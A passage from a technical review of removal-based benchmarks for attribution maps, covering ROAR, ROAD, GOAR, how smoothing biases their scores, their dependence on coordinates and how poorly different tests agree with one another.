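The processed maps get the better ROAR score, although nobody could use them to tell P from Q. The processing improves the score because it happens to suit the data. If the second pixel carried the label instead, the same processing would worsen the score by raising average accuracy from 75% to 100%.

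So a map with a better ROAR score doesn't necessarily contain more information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* draws this conclusion in the abstract of its 2026 version, and the argument for it is sound.

However, the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and for a Gaussian blur they practically are. The blur weakens fine detail but doesn't reduce any spatial frequency exactly to zero, so a computer could reverse it, apart from rounding errors. The blurred map then contains the same information as the original in a different form.

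The inequality also compares maps, whereas ROAR scores altered images. The 2023 version concluded that X̃′ can't contain more information about the explainer than X′ does, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the two explainers give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The tester deletes the first pixel either way, so the altered image doesn't reveal which explainer was used. Subtracting 0.4 from the first score in each map gives (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The tester now deletes a different pixel for each explainer, and the location of the visible gap shows which one was used. Processing has raised the altered image's information about the explainer from zero to one bit. The 2026 version accepts that the inequality ranks only the maps.

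### The smoothing experiments

Song and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (house numbers), and a ResNet-50 on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). They averaged five runs for each result. The attribution methods included the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and Grad-CAM, mostly with squared scores. They deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

They processed the maps in two ways. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel replaced each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. Max-pooling replaced each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. The table shows how often each method improved the benchmark result.

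| Benchmark | Gaussian blur | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The comparisons share datasets and networks, so they aren't independent, and the counts don't show how large the improvements were. But the direction of the effect is consistent. The effect was strongest on the bird photographs.

ROAD's results follow from how it fills gaps, which is by estimating each deleted pixel from its neighbours. This works well for an isolated pixel and badly in the middle of a large hole. A rough map makes many small holes, so ROAD restores much of the deleted evidence. It restores less with a smooth map, which makes fewer and larger holes.

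#### Measuring roughness

Song and colleagues measured the roughness of the masks by their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(M) = Σ |M(p) − M(q)|, over all pairs of adjacent pixels p and q

M is 1 where the tester deletes a pixel and 0 elsewhere, so its total variation counts the borders between deleted and kept pixels. A 5 × 5 square in the middle of an image has a total variation of 20. The same 25 pixels, scattered so that none touch each other or the edge of the image, have a total variation of 100.

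They then compared the unprocessed maps from different methods. For each combination of dataset and fraction deleted, total variation explained between 83% and 96% of the variance in accuracy after retraining. Rougher masks left accuracy higher, which is a worse score. This may explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in the original ROAR experiments.

The relationship is very strong, but each fitted line covers only about ten maps. The relationship also isn't proof that smoothness caused the better scores. A method that estimates importance more accurately may produce smoother maps because the important parts of a photograph tend to be connected.

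Grad-CAM was the exception in these experiments, as neither processing step helped it consistently. Its map is an enlarged coarse grid of scores, which is already so smooth that a one-pixel blur hardly changes which pixels rank highest.

### Deleting a block or scattered pixels

The clearest evidence of a bias comes from masks that know nothing about the model. For one control, Song and colleagues deleted pixels scattered at random across each bird photograph. For the other, they deleted a single randomly placed rectangle with the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining, in per cent:

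| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

With half the image removed, the retrained network's accuracy is 71% under ROAR's usual random control and 28% when the removed region is a random rectangle. ROAR treats lower accuracy as a better score, so the rectangle beats the control by 43 points.

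Smoother maps score better because neighbouring pixels are similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10, so one neighbour can predict about 79% of the variance in a missing pixel. If the correlation fell by the same factor with each further step, a pixel ten steps away would predict only about 10%.

When a tester deletes half the pixels at random, about 15 in 16 of the deleted pixels away from the image's edge still have at least one intact direct neighbour. A square hole covering half of a 224 × 224 pixel image is about 158 pixels wide. Only 2.5% of its pixels touch an intact one, and those at the centre are 79 pixels from the hole's edge. Such a hole can also hide a whole object, such as a bird, while scattered deletion leaves some pixels from every part of it.

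ROAR is therefore measuring a real loss of information, because removing a block destroys more evidence about the species than removing scattered pixels does. This loss comes from the structure of photographs and would occur with any model, so it would be a mistake to credit the explainer with it.

#### Fixed-model deletion prefers scattered pixels

Song and colleagues expected their findings to extend to other removal tests, but the bias can also run in the opposite direction. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control on an unchanged ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They generated 1,000 random maps, each with one soft, round blob, and made a rough counterpart for each map by scattering the blob's pixels over the image.

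| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| The same pixels scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |
| Input gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |

Deletion clearly favours the scattered map. This fits the results of Hooker and colleagues' random deletions, in which scattered holes disrupted the original network far more than a retrained one.

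The input gradient scores only 0.011 better than the random scattered map on deletion. Most of its apparent success on deletion could therefore come from the roughness of its map. Its advantage over the random map is much larger on insertion.

Muzellec and colleagues concluded that insertion minus deletion has no apparent bias towards smooth or rough maps, but their figures show a modest bias of 0.059 towards rough ones. This helps in interpreting their other results, because smooth maps start at a disadvantage.

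### Blurring can also remove noise

Blurring a map can improve its ranking of the pixels even if it removes information about the model. A removal test uses only the order of the scores, so the other information in the map doesn't affect the result. Blurring may expose information that noise had hidden in the raw map.

Suppose every pixel in one region has a true importance of 1 and every pixel in another has 0. The explainer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each score. A pixel from the important region then outranks one from the other region only 64% of the time. Averaging each score with those of its eight neighbours cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 2/3, and the important pixel ranks higher 86% of the time. Max-pooling over the same nine pixels raises the rate from 64% to about 72%.

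Although the blurred map contains no new information, it shows more accurately which pixels matter, so a better ROAR score would be justified. But this example assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar importance. If a model relied on one isolated pixel, blurring would spread that pixel's score over its surroundings and make the map less accurate.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) takes this more favourable view of good removal scores, suggesting that SmoothGrad does well because averaging reduces noise in the map and brings out features whose removal lowers accuracy. But in the original ROAR results on ImageNet, averaging without squaring made the input gradient's score slightly worse, so noise reduction can't be the whole explanation.

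#### Is the fine detail noise?

Muzellec and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on deleting pixels. For a small change ε to the image x, the gradient predicts the model's new output:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Filtering out the gradient's fine detail, even heavily, left the error in predicting the model's response close to that of the full gradient. Shuffling the gradient, or replacing it with zeros or random noise, produced a much larger error. The fine detail therefore contributed little to the prediction.

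They traced much of this detail to max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. The gradient flows back only through that value's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed similar patterns, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced them.

This is good evidence that a blur can discard fine detail with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that the filtered gradient is more accurate than the original, because the two had similar errors. The checkerboard is also part of the network's true gradient. It is noise to someone who wants to know which region matters, but it describes how the output responds to tiny changes in single pixels.

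Filtering also improved scores on the unchanged ResNet-50. The table shows insertion minus deletion for four methods, where higher is better.

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Muzellec and colleagues chose the strength of each filter to maximise this same score, though on separate images, so some improvement was to be expected. A general preference for blocks is unlikely to explain the gains, because the results for random maps suggest that the score slightly penalises smoothness. Noise removal is a better explanation. Under insertion, a smooth map that highlights the object may still have an advantage that a randomly placed blob lacks, because a recognisable piece of the photograph is restored early.

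#### Smoothing without deleting anything

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested smoothing on grids of four photographs from different classes. They used each method to explain one class and measured the share of positive scores that fell on the photograph of that class. The test deletes no pixels, so a bias towards removing blocks can't affect it.

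Blurring helped Integrated Gradients a great deal on both networks tested, VGG11 and ResNet-18. On VGG11, larger blurs gave better results. With the largest blur, its pixel-level map located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did, even though Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network. Blurring separated positive and negative scores that had been mixed together at a fine scale, concentrating the positive ones on the correct photograph and the negative ones elsewhere.

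The gradient multiplied by the input improved in the same way on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers, which recentre the network's internal values and can scramble the signs of the scores. Adding these layers to VGG11 removed the improvement there too. Blurring can uncover a signal only if the average of nearby scores is meaningful.

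They also built a version in which each class score depended on only one photograph, so the other three couldn't affect it. Here blurring made the maps slightly worse, because it spread attribution scores across the borders, incorrectly assigning them to photographs that had no influence on the class score.

These results show that smoothing can make a map more accurate, but they don't fully apply to the ROAR experiments. Rao and colleagues used much wider blurs, up to 257 pixels across on a grid 448 pixels wide, and relied on positive and negative scores cancelling. Song and colleagues used a blur of one pixel and mostly squared the scores, which leaves no negative scores to cancel.

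### Telling noise removal from a bias towards blocks

The random rectangle shows that ROAR gives better scores to blocks, but the effect is probably smaller for a lightly blurred map. A one-pixel blur produces many patches a few pixels wide, while the rectangle is a single hole covering half the image. A fairer control would apply the same blur to maps of random noise. These maps contain no signal for the blur to uncover, so any improvement in their ROAR score would have to come from the shape of the mask.

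A more informative experiment would move the masks. The tester would take each mask from a real map and shift it by a random distance, with any part that leaves one side of the image re-entering on the other. The moved mask keeps nearly the same roughness but no longer covers the pixels that the explainer chose. The tester would then run ROAR with the original and moved masks, both before and after blurring. With invented accuracies, the two explanations predict different results:

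| Position of the mask | Raw map | Blurred map, if only shape matters | Blurred map, if only noise removal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Moved | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Benefit of the explainer's choice | 5 points | 5 points | 20 points |

If blurring only makes the mask more block-like, it lowers accuracy further by the same amount whether the mask is in its original position or moved. If it instead removes noise, it lowers accuracy further only in the original position. Real results would probably fall in between, and the two effects may not simply add up, because position matters more for a larger hole.

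Photographers usually put the subject near the centre, so even a map that always highlights the middle of the image would beat its moved version. To account for this, the tester could also swap masks between photographs, which preserves any tendency to favour the centre. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heat maps for detectors of AI-generated images, similarly argues that a test should score each map against the best available trivial spatial pattern instead of a random map. For ROAR on photographs, a method should therefore have to beat a well-placed block.

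## Does it matter that pixels are removed one at a time?

A removal test deletes whole pixels, whatever the shape of the mask. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that this is the wrong way to remove evidence from an image, a geometric argument they first presented at a workshop in 2023. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so it is a point in a space with 3,072 axes. An attribution map with a score for each number is an arrow in the same space. The arrow usually points diagonally, but deleting a value can only move the image parallel to one axis, until that value equals the fill value.

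### The same points on different axes

Take two images with two pixels each, at (1, 1) and (4, 5). Park and colleagues assume that a retrained classifier can tell two images apart if at least one coordinate differs noticeably. If deleted pixels are set to zero, a tester must then delete both pixels before the classifier fails.

We can rotate the axes so that one runs parallel to the line between the points. The new first coordinate is then 0.6 times the first pixel plus 0.8 times the second, and the new second coordinate is 0.6 times the second pixel minus 0.8 times the first.

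| | Pixel axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First image | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Second image | (4, 5) | (6.4, −0.2) |
| Distance between them | 5 | 5 |
| Deletions needed | 2 | 1 |

The images haven't moved relative to each other, but one deletion now makes them identical. So a ROAR score depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. The same is true of ROAD and EVAL-X, which also remove information one pixel at a time.

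The mathematics is right, but this may not be a defect. Someone who asks which pixels mattered has already chosen to consider each pixel separately. In a table of medical data, a doctor wants separate scores for age and blood pressure, and would have little use for a score for 0.6 times age plus 0.8 times blood pressure. The objection is stronger for photographs, where a single pixel rarely means anything and the evidence is usually a pattern across many pixels.

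### Two maps that tie

Park and colleagues also object that deletion is all-or-none, since a pixel keeps all its information until the tester deletes it. Suppose two images differ by (1, 2, ε), where ε is too small to matter. The attribution map (1, 2, 0) points in nearly the same direction as this difference, while the map (2, 1, 0) doesn't. The tester deletes the second pixel first when using the better map and the first pixel first when using the worse one. Either way, one useful pixel remains and the classifier still succeeds. After two deletions it fails for both maps, so the two maps get the same score.

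This tie depends on the assumption that any one useful pixel is enough. Suppose instead that the images are the centres of two equally common classes, and that each pixel also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible accuracy then depends on the distance between the centres that remains after deletion:

| Pixels deleted | Map (1, 2, 0) | Map (2, 1, 0) |
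|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

ROAR now gives the better score to the map that matches the true difference. It can tell the maps apart when the pixels are individually weak, but not when each pixel is nearly conclusive by itself.

Maps that rank the pixels in the same order still get the same score, even if they point in different directions, as (1, 2, 0) and (1.9, 2, 0) do.

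### Removing words by degrees

Language researchers have raised the all-or-none objection too. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that two maps that select the same two top words get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, even if they rank those words differently. Their alternative removes part of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. In the soft version of comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%.

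Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test scored a real attribution map above a random one. Across five methods and four datasets, soft removal raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The higher shares are still close to the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. Ties count as failures in this measure, which may partly explain why the original tests scored so low.

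Soft removal also introduces a bias, because a map with higher scores overall changes more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026) correct for this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* by raising all the scores in a map to a power, chosen so that every map keeps the same expected share of the words.

Suppose one method scores three words 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04. If each score is the chance of keeping that word, the first method keeps 1.4 words on average and the second keeps 0.84. The second set of scores is the square of the first, so the correction makes the two sets identical. This makes the comparison fairer, but it discards some of the differences in size that soft removal was meant to use.

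### How GOAR works

Park and colleagues want a test that removes evidence gradually and in the direction of the attribution itself. GOAR does this in five steps.

1. Compute an attribution vector v for every image x.
2. Scale v to a chosen length and subtract it, which moves the image to x − v.
3. Add a small amount of random noise, w.
4. Use a diffusion model to turn x − v + w back into a realistic image.
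5. Train a new network on the resulting images and record which ones it misclassifies. Repeat with longer vectors.

Almost every point in the 3,072-dimensional space of images looks like television static. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved region called the data manifold. Subtracting an attribution vector usually moves an image partly along this region, towards other realistic images, and partly off it. GOAR's fourth step is meant to keep the movement along the region and undo the movement off it.

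A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise from images step by step. Park and colleagues treat the subtracted vector as noise, so a longer vector makes the model start from a noisier stage. The extra noise moves the starting point back another 160 of the model's 1,000 noise levels. They sample without further randomness to avoid altering important parts of the original image.

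#### Why subtraction alone leaks the class

Suppose a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The training data doesn't determine how the network should respond to other values there, so the attribution vectors may happen to contain 0.3 at that pixel for horses and −0.3 for ships. After subtraction, the corner is −0.3 in every horse photograph and 0.3 in every ship photograph. A new network could then identify the class from the corner alone, no matter how much of the horse or ship had been removed. A diffusion model trained on the original images should turn the corner black again.

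This resembles mask leakage, except that the clue is in the subtracted values instead of the positions of the gaps. An ablation, an experiment that leaves out one part of a method, suggests that the leak is serious. When Park and colleagues skipped the diffusion step, every attribution method did worse than a random vector on three image datasets. They also found grid-like patterns in the input gradients of the retrained networks, which did not appear when they used the diffusion model. GOAR therefore needs the projection to the manifold.

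#### Counting cumulative errors

Moving an image too far can make it easy to classify again. If two classes are at 1 and −1 on a line, moving each by 1 towards the other makes them coincide at 0. Moving each by 2 swaps them, so a new network can separate them perfectly. GOAR therefore counts an image as lost once a network has misclassified it at any strength, even if a later network gets it right.

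This solves the problem of classes swapping places, but it also accumulates ordinary mistakes. If five retrained networks are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the images are classified correctly by all five. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the effect would be smaller, and it affects a random vector too. But it still makes a GOAR score depend partly on how many strengths the tester tries.

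### Sixty-four equal coordinates

Park and colleagues first compared the tests on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 64 coordinates. In one class they all have a mean of 1 and in the other a mean of −1, with a variance of 0.3 in both. The input gradient of a simple network trained on this data points along the line between the two centres, which is the correct direction. They then mixed the gradient v with a random vector w of length 1:

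v(λ) = λv + (1 − λ)w

The vector is the original gradient at λ = 1 and pure noise at λ = 0. Under GOAR, performance fell faster and further as the vector came closer to the correct direction. ROAR and ROAD, both run with retraining, gave the same results at every noise level.

The geometry explains GOAR's success. The two class centres are 16 units apart, so moving each class 8 units towards the other brings the centres together. In 64 dimensions, a random vector of the same length typically moves a class only about 1 unit towards or away from the other centre.

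It also explains why ROAR couldn't separate the maps, and the tie looks correct here. A classifier that sees only one coordinate has an error rate of about 3.4%. Deleting 90% of the coordinates leaves about six, and a classifier that sees six has an error rate of about four in a million. ROAR therefore measures almost no drop in accuracy until nearly all the coordinates are deleted.

The maps should tie even with weaker coordinates. Because every coordinate carries the same amount of evidence, the correct direction gives them all scores of equal size, so the scores don't determine which to delete first. Adding noise can't make the deletion order worse, because the other 54 coordinates contain the same amount of information whichever ten a tester deletes.

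Data with unequal coordinates would be a fairer test of ROAR. Suppose only eight of the 64 coordinates differ between the classes, and the tester deletes coordinates in order of absolute score, largest first. With a correct map, the first eight deletions remove all eight of these and reduce accuracy to 50%. With a random map, they remove about one, and accuracy stays at practically 100%, so ROAR would easily distinguish the two maps.

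### Agreement with known coefficients

The next experiment uses the *OpenXAI* benchmark (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022). Its models include logistic regressions, which have one coefficient per feature, and the benchmark uses these coefficients as the correct explanation. One of its measures, feature agreement, is the share of a method's top features that are also among the top features by coefficient. OpenXAI averages this share over different numbers of top features.

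Park and colleagues checked whether the attribution methods that agreed best with the coefficients also caused the largest drops in GOAR, ROAR and EVAL-X. The table shows the correlations for Adult (people's incomes), HELOC (applications for home-equity credit) and an artificial dataset.

| Dataset | Measure of agreement | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Top features | +0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
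| Adult | Top features with the right sign | +0.15 | −0.77 | +0.75 |
| HELOC | Top features | +0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Artificial | Top features | +0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

GOAR had the highest correlation in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered three datasets and six measures of agreement.

GOAR's win is probably less decisive than it looks, because it rests on a few large differences. In Agarwal and colleagues' results for Adult, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all had a feature agreement of about 1.00. The gradient multiplied by the input and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both scored 0.36, and random attributions scored 0.19. If the scores were similar in the GOAR experiment, a high correlation mainly shows that GOAR ranks those first three methods above the others.

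This definition of a correct answer gives the gradient group an advantage, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. Ordinary Integrated Gradients multiplies by each feature's distance from the reference, which would break that proportionality, so OpenXAI presumably used a version without the multiplication.

GOAR favours the same methods because subtracting the coefficients is the most direct way to change a linear model's output. The benchmark and the test therefore rest on the same assumption about what an attribution should be, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

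ROAR's negative correlations may be due more to signs and leakage than to the axes. In a logistic regression with two classes, the gradient for one class is the exact opposite of the gradient for the other. If each map explains its own row's class, ROAR deletes the columns with positive coefficients from one class's rows and those with negative coefficients from the other's. A retrained model can then do very well by using the gaps to identify the class, so the maps that best match the coefficients would get the worst ROAR scores. Deleting features by the absolute value of their attributions would prevent this without changing the geometry.

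### Images and tables

Park and colleagues also compared six attribution methods and a random vector on data without a known answer. The image datasets were handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Especially on the first two, ROAR and ROAD hardly separated the methods, and every method did worse than random. GOAR separated them clearly, both on the images and on three small tables about irises, raisins and wine. For the tables, EVAL-X replaced ROAD because a table has no neighbouring pixels to fill gaps from. The input gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best.

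A test can separate methods clearly and still rank them in the wrong order, and another proposed repair of ROAR ranks them differently. When Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and retrained, Integrated Gradients beat both. Each group takes its results as a sign that its own test works. Both sets of experiments used the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so the choice of data is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement.

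GOAR's random control is also easy to beat. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/55 of its length in any given direction, and most of the rest is noise that a diffusion model removes, so the projected image is likely to end up close to the original. A vector made from the image's own edges, or from an attribution map for a different photograph, would be harder to beat because the diffusion model would probably remove less of it.

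### What the diffusion model changes

Cai and colleagues object that testers lose precise control over what they remove when they use generative models. ROAR replaces a known set of pixels with a known value, whereas a GOAR projection may change every pixel, and the result depends on what the diffusion model learned.

The objection seems right. If the tester subtracts the evidence that a digit is a 7, the nearest realistic image may be a 1. The diffusion model would then complete the 1, and the new network would get more evidence for the wrong class and less for the right one. A larger drop in performance could reflect what the diffusion model added. Inpainting has a similar problem, but GOAR can alter the whole image, not just the deleted part.

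Cai and colleagues also think a test should remove features by setting them to the attribution method's reference, because the scores are defined relative to it. This is less persuasive as a criticism of GOAR, because the input gradient has no reference, and filling removed features with the reference used by Integrated Gradients favours that method.

Park and colleagues also acknowledge that a diffusion model may fail to remove unrealistic changes that vary slowly across the image. Any that survive could leak the class and keep accuracy high, which would count against the attribution method. Smooth maps contain more slow variation, so GOAR may penalise smoothness where ROAR rewards it, though the published experiments don't test this.

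They also list computing time as a drawback, but projecting all of CIFAR-10 took only three to four minutes on one graphics card. That is probably much less time than retraining the ResNet-18 classifier, which they trained for up to 200 passes through the data. The need for a good diffusion model of the data is likely to be the larger obstacle.

### A direction or a ranking?

Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels rather than to find meaningful directions in the data. They still hold that deletion can't distinguish maps that differ only in how they score the relevant pixels. But most people who look at a heat map want to know which parts of the image mattered, so the concession applies to the usual purpose of these tests.

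Whether it covers the gradient is harder to say, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, not of deletion. Take the linear model

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂

at the point x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 3. The gradient is (2, 1), so the output is more sensitive to x₁. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.2, however, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3. The gradient is correct about sensitivity and would still give a poor order for deletion.

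OpenXAI includes a test that suits the gradient better, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes. The test adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features instead of deleting them. On the Adult dataset, Agarwal and colleagues found that this changed the predicted probability by 0.124 when features were ranked by the gradient and by 0.062 when they were ranked by the gradient multiplied by the input. The effect of a small change depends mostly on the feature's coefficient, while the effect of deletion also depends on how far the feature's value is from the fill value.

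A single map can't generally serve both purposes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that, for networks made of linear pieces, no map can in general both stay the same throughout a piece, as a gradient does, and add up to the model's full output. This is because a linear model with D inputs has D coefficients and a constant term, but a map has only D numbers.

#### Is GOAR independent of coordinates?

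The full title of the GOAR paper calls the method coordinate-invariant. That holds, at least in principle, for rotations like the one in the two-pixel example, because the gradient rotates with the data. It doesn't hold for changes of scale. Suppose a model's output rises by 1.2 for each decade of age. With age recorded in decades, subtracting the gradient lowers it by 1.2 decades, or 12 years. With age recorded in years, the gradient is 0.12, so subtracting it lowers age by only 0.12 years. Scaling the whole gradient to a fixed length doesn't help, because the balance between age and the other features still changes.

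Deletion, by contrast, depends on the choice of axes but not on their scale. Once the ranking is fixed, removing the age column destroys the same information whether age is in years or decades, but rotating the axes changes which features can be removed. GOAR does depend on scale, so using it on tables with mixed units requires a justified choice of scale.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a similar problem with gradients taken with respect to a model's weights. Rescaling the weights can put any chosen set of components at the top of the ranking without changing the function the model computes. Input gradients don't change under this rescaling, since the model remains the same function of its inputs, but they do change if the inputs are expressed in different units.

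Some attribution methods produce different maps when the data is merely shifted by a constant. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and one for pixels coded from −1 to 0. The two networks had the same gradient maps but different maps for the gradient multiplied by the input and for Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. Using a black image as the reference in both codings made the Integrated Gradients maps match. GOAR subtracts whatever vector a method supplies, so it can't remove a map's dependence on how the pixels are coded.

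## Do removal tests agree with one another and with known answers?

The removal tests described so far disagree about which attribution methods are best. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best under ROAR on ImageNet, the input gradient and SmoothGrad did best under GOAR, and Integrated Gradients did best under Cai and colleagues' keep-and-retrain test. Researchers can check a test's reliability, meaning how consistent its results are, or try it on problems with known answers for evidence of its validity, meaning whether it measures the right thing. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, since bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are consistent and still wrong.

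### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used reliability statistics from psychological testing. They ranked the attribution methods separately on each of 10,000 images and measured how far the rankings agreed. The model was a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The maps came from the size of the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, a version of SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the network) and a Sobel edge filter.

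They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, in MoRF or LeRF order, with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours. They left out ROAR because it needs a lot of computation and can only score a method over a whole dataset, not a single map.

Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. MoRF with the mean colour had the highest alpha, 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge filter. With random colours, MoRF reached 0.22. LeRF never exceeded 0.30.

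In the simplest case, with two methods and many images, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. An alpha of 0.48 corresponds to winning on 85% of images, and 0.65 to 90%. A method that wins on 60% of images gets an alpha of only 0.04, although over 10,000 images it would almost certainly win more often than it lost. Rankings may also vary because a method really is more accurate on some images than on others. Low alphas are therefore a good reason not to judge a single map by its removal score, but they are weaker evidence against the averages that most papers report.

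However, the averages conflicted too. With the mean colour, the gradient multiplied by the input came first under MoRF and last under LeRF. The edge filter, which ignores the network, was among the best under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes:

- Edge-like maps give low scores to flat areas of colour, and painting over a flat area with the mean colour removes little information.
- The gradient multiplied by the input and SHAP both give negative scores, so LeRF starts with the pixels that count most strongly against the predicted class. These methods did worse than random over all images but better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with at most 80% confidence. When a network is already almost certain, deleting evidence against its answer can hardly raise its confidence.

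They also correlated the MoRF and LeRF areas across images. The correlation ranged from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. If these correlations use the raw drops, a positive value means that images with good MoRF scores tend to have bad LeRF scores. Perhaps the classifier stops recognizing some images after almost any deletion.

A third score, the single-feature correlation, compares each pixel's attribution with the drop in output when only that pixel changes. Its correlation with the MoRF area was at most 0.34.

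Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one dataset, so they present these results only as an illustration that removal scores can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted the same approach to reliability.

### Separating the deletion order from the fill

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) traces much of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF to the fill value. Suppose that, with a mild fill, deleting regions in random order gives an area under the curve of 0.8. A MoRF curve's area can then be up to 0.8 lower, but a LeRF curve's can be only 0.2 higher. A disruptive fill that lowers the random-order area to 0.2 reverses these limits. In either case, one order has little room to separate good maps from bad ones.

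They therefore add the two gains over random deletion:

(R − MoRF area) + (LeRF area − R) = LeRF area − MoRF area

R cancels out. They call the result the symmetric relevance gain.

To test it, they ranked the same attribution methods in 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF, but only seven under the combined score. Those seven differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the score across set-ups was 0.0110 under MoRF, 0.0128 under LeRF and 0.0005 under the combined score.

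The fill had the largest effect on R, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. Of the two ResNet-50s, only the one trained on heavily altered images stayed confident when mean-coloured patches covered much of the photograph. This supports Hooker and colleagues' view that a fill is neutral only to a model that has learned to ignore it.

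The subtraction removes the fill's effect on the random curve, but a fill can also change which regions appear to matter. Picard and colleagues found that rankings by insertion minus deletion, which is the same calculation when both use one fill, were not stable across ten fills. They probably had more methods with similar scores, because they compared more than 15, whereas Blücher and colleagues compared six and a random baseline. Combining the scores from the two removal orders can also hide a real difference. On ImageNet, for example, SmoothGrad-Squared succeeded at finding dispensable pixels but not sufficient ones.

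### Agreement across models and datasets

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison of eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets. They tested 13 network-dataset pairs in both deletion orders, making 26 cases, and called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation exceeded 0.8.

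| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order, MoRF or LeRF | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is fairly strict. Swapping only first and fourth place among eight methods lowers the correlation to 0.79. Rankings may also correctly differ between networks, because a method can describe one architecture better than another. The disagreement between MoRF and LeRF is harder to justify, since both orders used the same network, images and maps.

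Rankings were much steadier within one training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the order at epoch 200 was almost the same as at epochs 100 and 150. The researchers also tried ROAD on two of the pairings. ROAD had made the two orders agree better on CIFAR-10, but here none of the correlations between the resulting rankings was strong.

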